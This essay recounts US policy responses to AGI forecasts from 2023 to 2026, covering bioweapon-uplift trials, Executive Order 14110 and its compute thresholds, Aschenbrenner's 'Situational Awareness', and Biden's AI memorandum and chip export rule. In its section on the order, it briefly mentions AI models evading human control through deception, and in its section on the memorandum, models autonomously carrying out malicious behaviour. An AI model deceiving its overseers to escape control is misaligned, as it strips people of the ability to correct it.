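Amodei's prediction was for the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The first tests gave it little support. In January 2024 RAND published the results of an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and found no measurable difference in how workable the plans were. The same month, OpenAI reported on a trial with 100 people, half of them trained biologists. Those who used GPT-4 had at most a slight advantage, too small to be statistically significant.

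The companies changed their assessment in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a person with basic technical training make such a weapon. In one Anthropic trial, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on planning as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, almost exactly two years after the hearing.

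But someone with a good plan may still be unable to make a weapon. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps.

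Amodei was therefore roughly right about when developers would stop being able to dismiss the danger. The evidence doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 could supply "all the missing pieces" to a beginner. It is much less informative about the far stronger models of late 2026. Amodei did not forecast an attack, so the absence of one would not refute his forecast.

### Schumer's forums and the Senate roadmap

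Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and Senators Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums." Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, counts two subcommittee hearings on AI the day before the first forum. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first forum, along with labor and civil rights leaders. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren objected that senators should question such people in public.

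The eighth forum, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell attended, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that had warned about superintelligence for two decades. Schumer also invited people who thought the fears were exaggerated, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the investor Martin Casado. The participants' written statements are public, but there is no transcript, so it is unclear which of them persuaded anyone.

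The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for Senate committees. They wrote that it was highly uncertain whether general-purpose systems would achieve AGI, and that there was no wide agreement on what the term meant. They asked committees to define AGI with experts' help, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. They were much more specific about funding, endorsing at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development, a level that the National Security Commission on AI had proposed in 2021.

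A year of warnings had persuaded the Senate's leaders that AGI, which the commission had thought decades away, was worth investigating. They did not adopt a short timeline, and the spending target came from the older argument about competition.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, oversaw the work on the order, and Ben Buchanan, formerly of the Georgetown center, was the White House special adviser on AI. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, and that it had added to his worries.

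The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The definition gave three examples of risks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order did not mention AGI or predict when it would come.

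Companies had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model, so the requirement was much weaker than the licenses Altman had proposed.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested. The act lets the government collect information from companies about the country's ability to supply its defense. Critics, including business groups and Republican senators, said Congress had written the law to secure steel and aircraft parts, not to supervise software. Supporters replied that the Commerce Department had long used the act to require companies to answer surveys, and that requiring reports was a modest extension. Courts never settled the dispute because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

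Until Commerce wrote more detailed criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. The model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the sum is:

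6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

That model would just exceed the threshold. GPT-4 almost certainly did not, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The number therefore reflected officials' expectation that models several times larger than GPT-4 would appear soon and might be dangerous. Officials wanted to hear about such models in advance. A forecast about the next generation or two of models is easier to defend than a date for AGI. Computing power was also a crude measure of danger, and Altman had told Ossoff that any threshold based on it would have to change as algorithms improved. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold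 a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

### RAND and the drafting

The order resembles Matheny's April testimony closely enough to compare them line by line:

| | Matheny, April 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act |
| Computing clusters | More than 1,000 AI chips | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second |
| Training runs | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 10^26 operations |
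| Model size | More than 100 billion parameters | At least tens of billions of parameters |

The two figures for training runs are closer than they look if Matheny counted operations as the 2022 chip rule did, multiplying them by the length in bits of the numbers involved. His threshold would then equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on the 16-bit numbers common in training. The White House set a far more lenient threshold for clusters, equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

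In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and a RAND spokesman confirmed it. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Together with the matching provisions, these reports make the order the best-documented case up to that point of the AI safety network influencing a federal rule.

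It doesn't show that RAND wrote the order or that its funder chose the contents. Matheny had made the proposal openly to a Senate subcommittee six months earlier. Officials often ask RAND for technical help, and the public record doesn't establish whether they took the reporting idea from RAND or asked its staff to work out the details of an idea they already had.

### Present harms and large companies

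Many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions thought the extinction warnings drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Others suspected a commercial motive. Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to bring about rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

The hearings only partly support the first complaint. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says that the July session focused "a surprising amount" on existential risk. But in May, Altman said that the senators had spent most of their time on current risks. The people giving the warnings also sometimes raised both kinds of risk. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, written for the group behind the pause letter, Aguirre (2023) named discrimination and disinformation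 in the same sentence as existential danger.

Biden's order also covered both. It had separate sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, and it led to binding instructions in March 2024 for federal agencies whose AI systems affect people's rights. Congress passed neither a licensing law for advanced AI nor a national privacy law before its term ended in January 2025. If concern about the distant danger had displaced concern about the present ones, Congress would probably have passed at least a law about the distant danger.

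The commercial objection is stronger. At the May hearing Altman said the burden of regulation should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on startups or open-source projects. Marcus agreed and warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules look strict but mainly keep out small competitors. Later in the hearing Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften their AI law, which made the company's enthusiasm for regulation look selective.

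Big companies disagreed about regulation. IBM's Montgomery, for example, opposed a new agency. The order's threshold effectively exempted small developers, since a training run of 10^26 operations cost far more than they could afford.

The conflict was sharpest over models that anyone can download and modify. In April, Matheny wanted to prevent developers from freely sharing the most capable ones, and in July, Bengio advised against releasing more large models this way. Both worried about misuse, but restricting these models would also have protected companies that sell access to closed ones. The order called for a Commerce Department study rather than imposing restrictions, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting open models for the time being.

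## 2024: "Situational Awareness" and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In May 2023 Altman told senators under oath that he was not sure how long AGI would take. On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of his former employees, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page online essay series. In it he argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the US government would end up running the effort to build it.

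Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) reports that Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. He said the company's real grievance was a memo in which he called its security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. An AI governance expert told Goldman that most of the essay was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". That makes the essay a useful record of what people in San Francisco believed at the time.

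### Counting orders of magnitude

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, and half of one is roughly threefold.

He used Epoch AI's estimates for computing power. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 4 × 10^21 operations, and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. He put the increase at 3,000- to 10,000-fold. Part of it was a one-time jump when OpenAI moved from a small experiment to a whole data center. The longer trend was about half an order of magnitude a year. Algorithmic progress was harder to measure because the labs had stopped publishing their best methods. Studies of image recognition from 2012 to 2021 had found gains of about half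 an order of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The best guess is higher than the trends alone would give:

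(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 years = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold

Five orders of magnitude would be a 100,000-fold increase, ten times as much as four orders. The extra factor of ten could come from a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which Aschenbrenner called only plausible. It could also come from a longer period of growth, since GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027 are nearly five years apart, though he writes of four.

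He added a kind of progress that this scale does not measure, which he called "unhobbling". Developers can get much more from an existing model by training it to follow instructions, giving it tools such as a web browser, or letting it reason step by step before it answers. On a set of tasks METR used, the basic version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time. By mid-2024, further training and better supporting software had raised the rate to nearly 40%.

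Aschenbrenner expected large gains from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. Research on the board game Hex had found that using 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could substitute for about one order of magnitude more in training. If language models behaved the same way, four orders of magnitude more thinking would match about three orders of magnitude more training compute, or very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

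He extrapolated from these numbers to AGI by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He argued that another increase of about the same size should produce systems that outperform people with PhDs, and that unhobbling should turn them from chatbots into something like remote coworkers. He defined AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Millions of copies, he argued, could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, with superintelligence following by 2030.

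The analogy is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers can roughly estimate effective compute, but school years are not a unit of machine ability. GPT-4 beat most high school students on exams but could not finish an afternoon's work on its own. The low end of Aschenbrenner's range, three orders of magnitude, is also considerably smaller than the earlier jump.

Aschenbrenner admitted that the error bars were large, and he was most worried about running out of text. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on about half as much text as remained in a widely used copy of the web after simple removal of duplicates. He wrote that progress could stall unless the labs found ways to learn more from limited data. He first called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but later wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." A busy official would probably have remembered the more confident statement.

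An addendum explains why he expected AGI this decade. He had once thought it arbitrary to favor any one decade, but changed his mind after deciding that the real uncertainty was how many orders of magnitude AGI requires. The world would pass through about ten of them in the 2020s, compared with one or 1.5 per decade when progress depended on Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary chips. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate, because a trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most an economy can afford. So AGI would probably come within five or ten years, or else it might be a long way off. This argument does not depend on 2027 being the right year.

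### From the forecast to a government project

Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to improve their security first. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he distinguished between a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the system, and the algorithmic secrets behind it. He argued that a spy would gain little by stealing GPT-4's weights, but that with the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own burst of progress and the American lead would vanish. Protecting weights from theft by a state would take years of work on hardware and data centers, so a lab that expected AGI in three or four years had to begin at once.

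Aschenbrenner also thought protecting the secrets was urgent because the labs were already developing the methods that AGI would need, and an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

RAND's research supports parts of this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A later RAND report describes algorithmic insights as far harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

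Aschenbrenner next turned to the military value of a lead over China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he used the Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can do. The American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

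Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its systems, but with only a two-month lead it would feel it had to keep going. Amodei had made the same argument to the Senate in 2023 when he spoke of "breathing room". Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty as "fanciful", because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He thought that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

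In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared Washington's response to AI with its response to Covid, when officials did little in the early weeks and then, within a month, Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He suggested that the government might work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, and that the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture. He thought a private chief executive should no more control superintelligence than a nuclear arsenal. He called his claim descriptive rather than normative, but also argued that the project was the only sane option and that it would be better to start earlier. He was not confident that the government would run it well.

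These steps depend to different degrees on when AGI arrives. Any company with valuable secrets has reason to vet its staff and limit who knows what, whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Cutting data centers off from the internet and constantly monitoring researchers would cost much more, and make sense only if dangerous models are close. The case for a lead over China depends on how fast progress becomes once AI does the research, so it would be equally strong if that happened in 2045. The government project requires the most assumptions. AGI has to come soon, progress has to accelerate after that, and officials have to believe both in time to act.

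### Who read it in Washington

Goldman writes that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around "like the juiciest classified NSA assessment", but names none of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, remembered guessing that "some general or national security person" would read it and demand action.

The best-known public endorsement of "Situational Awareness" came from Ivanka Trump, who praised it on social media in 2024. She held no office, and her father was then running for president. Joshua Steinman, who had run cyber policy at the National Security Council in Donald Trump's first term but was also out of government, discussed AI policy that year on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The chapter list for the episode, *AI Under Trump?*, has an entry for the "Ashenbrenner Model", but it does not show who raised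 the subject or whether Steinman agreed.

Other readers worked on policy from outside. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) responded to the essay within two months in Lawfare, a national security law publication. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave a general audience ten takeaways from it. By October 2025, according to Goldman, Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers, again unnamed.

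There is good evidence that people close to power knew of the essay, but no named official is on record as having changed a decision because of it. The Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, also dealt with the theft of AI secrets, but Biden had ordered the memorandum in October 2023, before the essay appeared.

### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan panel that Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and it has a reputation for hawkish proposals. On November 19, 2024, it released its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), Cleveland said the commissioners had approved the report unanimously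 and had chosen ten of its 32 recommendations by vote as particularly important.

The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as quoted in The Washington Times (2024). These are different standards, because a system could equal people at everything without beating the best of them at anything. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders before almost all others.

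The commissioners offered very little evidence for their top recommendation. Their report of nearly 800 pages mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with that proposal. It documents China's wish to lead the world in AI, which is a much broader aim than building AGI. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies on February 1, 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner's essay was published. An analyst from the Georgetown center testified, and one from RAND testified about how the Chinese military might use generative AI for propaganda.

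Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, was more definite. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). He gave faster permits for data centers as an example of how to speed up AI development. Helberg later became an under secretary of state in the second Trump administration.

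The idea came from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Chuck Schumer. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that when he "put this idea on the table", he said his colleagues should assume that China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is an argument for acting without evidence of a Chinese program. It may be sensible if coming second would be a disaster, and Kuiken believed it would leave the United States at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

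When an Axios reporter asked Kuiken about people losing control of AGI, he answered as if the question were which government should own it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were risks to confront along the way. Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to hold a lead partly so that it could slow down at a critical moment.

Aschenbrenner's essay may well have made the commission's proposal easier to take seriously, but no public document shows that it caused the proposal. The timing fits, both use the Manhattan Project as a metaphor, and Kuiken's plan to work through contracts with industry resembles Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one distressed reader assumed the connection and wrote that "we contributed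 to this". But Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in the interview, and he could have met the idea elsewhere. He had worked for the senator who organized the 2023 AI forums, and according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the essay made the idea widely known.

Congress has never created or funded the recommended program. In February 2025 the commissioners were still taking their report to lawmakers, who were busy with the budget. In the defense bill it passed that December, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

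### Objections and replies

Kannegieter complained that Aschenbrenner had built the case for imminent AGI on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Other readers asked what was growing by orders of magnitude, since he moved between computing power, effective compute and ability. He had partly answered this in the text by defining effective compute and citing evidence that models improve predictably as it grows. But predictable improvement on tests does not show how much improvement AGI requires.

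Some readers accepted Aschenbrenner's technical forecast but rejected his political one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, for example, considered it plausible that AI would soon automate all cognitive jobs and become essential to military competition, but denied that the government would therefore take over the labs. The United States buys most of its weapons from private companies, so it could regulate and pay the labs without absorbing them. Aschenbrenner allowed for loose arrangements of this kind, which makes his prediction harder to refute, because almost any large defense contract could count as "some form" of government project.

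The sharpest criticism concerned China. Aaronson worried that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner did not share their view. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that talk of a race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chinese officials who read that Washington plans to win a decisive military advantage would have good reason to start the program it fears.

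Aschenbrenner in effect replied that China would notice AGI anyway as the technology improved, so the United States should prepare. He had been more careful than Helberg in describing the present. In June 2024 he wrote that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take AGI fully seriously, while five months later Helberg, a commissioner, described the race as already under way.

Even some people who wanted American leadership in AI disliked the Manhattan Project as a model. A writer in Lawfare called it too narrow and preferred the Apollo program, which drew on more of society. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier commission on AI, and two co-authors argued that a government crash program could backfire (Fortune, 2025).

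When he published the essay, Aschenbrenner also launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which bets on chip, power and infrastructure companies. Goldman reports that by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Some former colleagues accused him of turning warnings about AI into a sales pitch. He has a conflict of interest, because his holdings gain value when other investors come to expect AGI, whether or not it arrives.

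Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, defended the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to back his beliefs with his own money. A spokesperson said almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund, which is decent evidence of his sincerity. The fund's returns are much weaker evidence about AGI, because chip and power stocks can do well on ordinary demand for chatbots.

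### The forecast in December 2026

Computing power has grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts growth in the leading labs' total capacity at around fourfold for 2026. His trend required a little more than threefold a year. The comparison slightly favors him, because the labs use much of that capacity to serve customers and run experiments rather than to train a single very large model.

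He also correctly predicted that models would learn to think for longer. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. He had predicted that models would soon match experts on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. At the time, the best model scored about 60% and specialists about 80%. By late 2025, the top models scored above 90%.

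Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI, by his own definition, still has a year to come true. Judging by METR's 2026 findings on long tasks and on the pace of Anthropic's research, the best models are much closer to automating the work of an AI researcher than most critics expected in 2024, though they cannot yet do all of it.

The prediction about leaks is hard to check, since a successful theft might never become public. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released its first. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Either the secrets leaked almost immediately, or capable researchers could work out the methods independently. If the second explanation is right, locking down the labs would have preserved their lead for less time than he thought.

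Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been his least accurate. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and points to commercial deals and looser export controls where Aschenbrenner had expected a security crackdown. The leading labs have not merged, and their researchers do not work in a secure government facility. Aschenbrenner expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and the government to have one running by 2028. The commission raised the question in 2024, but Congress did not pursue it.

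## October 2024–January 2025: Biden's security staff plan for powerful AI

While Congress ignored the call for an AGI Manhattan Project, Biden White House officials worked on a less dramatic plan. They would leave the labs privately owned, test their models, help guard their secrets, and keep most of the chips for training frontier models in the United States and allied countries. They set out the plan in a national security memorandum in October 2024 and a chip export rule in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. By March, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, was saying publicly that something close to AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term.

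### The October memorandum

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. His 2023 executive order had called for the memorandum, and officials in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) described about a year of work on it. The memorandum aims for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and build international rules with allies. A classified annex covers more sensitive matters, such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

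In one paragraph on the pace of progress, the drafters conceded that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but wrote that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". They listed better algorithms, more efficient chips, industry's willingness to invest and larger training data sets. Aschenbrenner had extrapolated from much the same trends to predict AGI by 2027. The drafters concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", and gave no date for AGI.

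Their orders to agencies suggest that they took fast progress seriously:

- The National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review whether US intelligence paid enough attention to foreign threats against the AI industry.
- The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models could hack. The Energy Department had the same deadline for tests of nuclear risks.
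- Several departments were to help foreign AI experts enter the country, and the White House chief of staff's office was to speed up permits for data centers and power lines.
- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to buy AI faster, under a separate framework that would prohibit some uses and require safeguards for others.

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with AI developers on safety testing. Within 180 days it was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. The tests would check whether the models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last two checks are the closest the memorandum comes to San Francisco's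 worries about loss of control and automated AI research. The institute could not force a company to take part, and it could not stop a release.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Its orders with 90-day deadlines came due two days into Trump's term, and those with 180-day deadlines came due in April. The American Institute of Physics, which follows science policy, noted that much of the work would therefore be up to the next administration.

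### Sullivan's two futures

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), a speech on the day of the signing, Sullivan said that over four years he had met scientists, lab chief executives, cloud companies and civil society groups, and that they disagreed about how AI would develop. Some expected AI abilities to keep growing exponentially, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought progress had stalled or soon would, and that applying existing AI would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views, but said the government had to prepare for "the entire spectrum of possibilities" in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

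He nevertheless wanted the government to hurry, because a rival with weaker models could win by putting them to use sooner. He thought the United States needed tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power within a few years, or risked falling behind. He also thought a country that built its digital infrastructure around Chinese technology might find it expensive to switch later.

None of these reasons depends on AGI. Slow military purchasing, for example, would worry a national security adviser even if AI had stopped improving. But each delay matters more if progress is fast. By January Sullivan sounded more alarmed. According to Axios, he warned in his last days in office that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead.

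### Chips for the whole world

Since 2022 the chip controls had mainly targeted China. Chinese companies could get around them by smuggling chips through other countries or renting computing power there. On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced a rule covering exports to nearly the whole world. The rule exempted 18 allies and capped exports to about 120 countries, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

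| Countries | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | No license needed for companies based there or in the United States |
| About 120 others, from India to the Gulf states | License needed for larger orders; approval likely up to a national cap, then refusal |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries | Refusal presumed, whatever the quantity |

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, gives the default national cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units:

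790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Small orders did not count toward the cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the exemption covered orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, but the legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), made this an annual limit for each customer. Data center companies that met security standards could apply for much larger amounts. Defense One (2025) puts one such allowance at 320,000 chips over two years.

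The largest American cloud companies could get a single authorization to build almost anywhere. In return, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they would have to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States and three quarters in the United States and allied countries. They could put no more than 7% in any one other country.

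The national cap was not low by the standards of the time. Chips in training typically run at around 40% of their top speed, which for an H100 means about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could reach the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

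The cap would have started to matter for models ten or a hundred times larger, so it suited a future in which AI kept improving with scale better than one in which AI had plateaued.

Commerce also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. Developers would need a license to send many countries the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the requirement also covered some models trained abroad on American chips. Companies based in the United States or allied countries could still run their models in most places if they stored the weights securely. Models that anyone could download were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best downloadable model. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted some closed models.

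### Why the hurry, and who objected

The Commerce Department justified the rule by pointing to the danger of misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited two government assessments from 2024. The intelligence agencies had warned that AI could help with cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction, and the Department of Homeland Security had warned that it could make such weapons easier to develop. The framework's only statement about future progress was that improvements "may continue" as developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models.

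The case for acting quickly depended more on where companies were about to build. Sullivan had said in October that they planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars around the world and needed to know the rules. Data centers are hard to move once built, so an official who thought the next few years would be decisive had good reason to influence the choice of sites at once. The administration also had to publish the rule before January 20 or leave it to Trump, though exporters would have until May 15 to comply.

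Chip and cloud companies tried to stop the rule. Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud computing company Oracle, called it "wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) and predicted that it would be among the most destructive regulations ever to hit the US technology industry. Ned Finkle of Nvidia complained of a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", as quoted in Combs's *Nvidia says new Biden AI rules undermine US interests* (2025). Two chip industry associations wrote to Biden in protest, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). The companies had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia, for example, earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, Fortune (2025) reported.

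A stronger objection came from outside the chip industry. Harithas (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS, argued that countries in the middle group would resent relying on Washington's goodwill while it deliberately kept them a generation behind. Officials seemed to expect these countries either to seek a place among the close allies or to turn to China. Harithas thought some might band together instead, which could have weakened the American-led system the rule was supposed to spread.

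The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, Commerce told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The department said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, echoing both kinds of critic.

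### Buchanan explains himself

Buchanan gave the fullest account of the thinking behind these policies on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in the episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 4, 2025). Klein opened by saying that people in labs and government had been telling him AGI was two or three years away. Many of them had previously expected it to take five to fifteen years.

Buchanan's forecast was more cautious than the episode's title. He expected "extraordinarily capable" AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI, which he defined as a system that could do almost any mental task a person can, and he was not sure such a system would arrive in the next four years. He did expect "something like that", a system with remarkable breadth that exceeded human ability in some cases. When Klein asked whether it would replace people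 in demanding jobs, Buchanan said it would, then added "or key parts" of those jobs.

He based this view on "trend lines that looked very clear" from the White House, where he had no company's interests to serve. He said the labs rarely lobbied him for particular policies, though they did want more electricity. Mostly they told him that powerful AI was "coming much sooner than you think" and that the government should prepare. He said they had not asked for the 2023 requirement to report safety tests, and some disliked it.

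Buchanan wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and said he did not regret the chip controls "for a second". He worried about AI-assisted hacking and about a Chinese state with far greater power to watch its citizens. He said America would ideally use its lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China too. He had flown to Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. Klein thought it was "pretty damn antagonistic" to deny China the chips for the most important technology of the next era. Buchanan, who had studied how countries misread each other's intentions, replied that refusing to sell a product is not a declaration of war, but granted that Beijing might see it differently.

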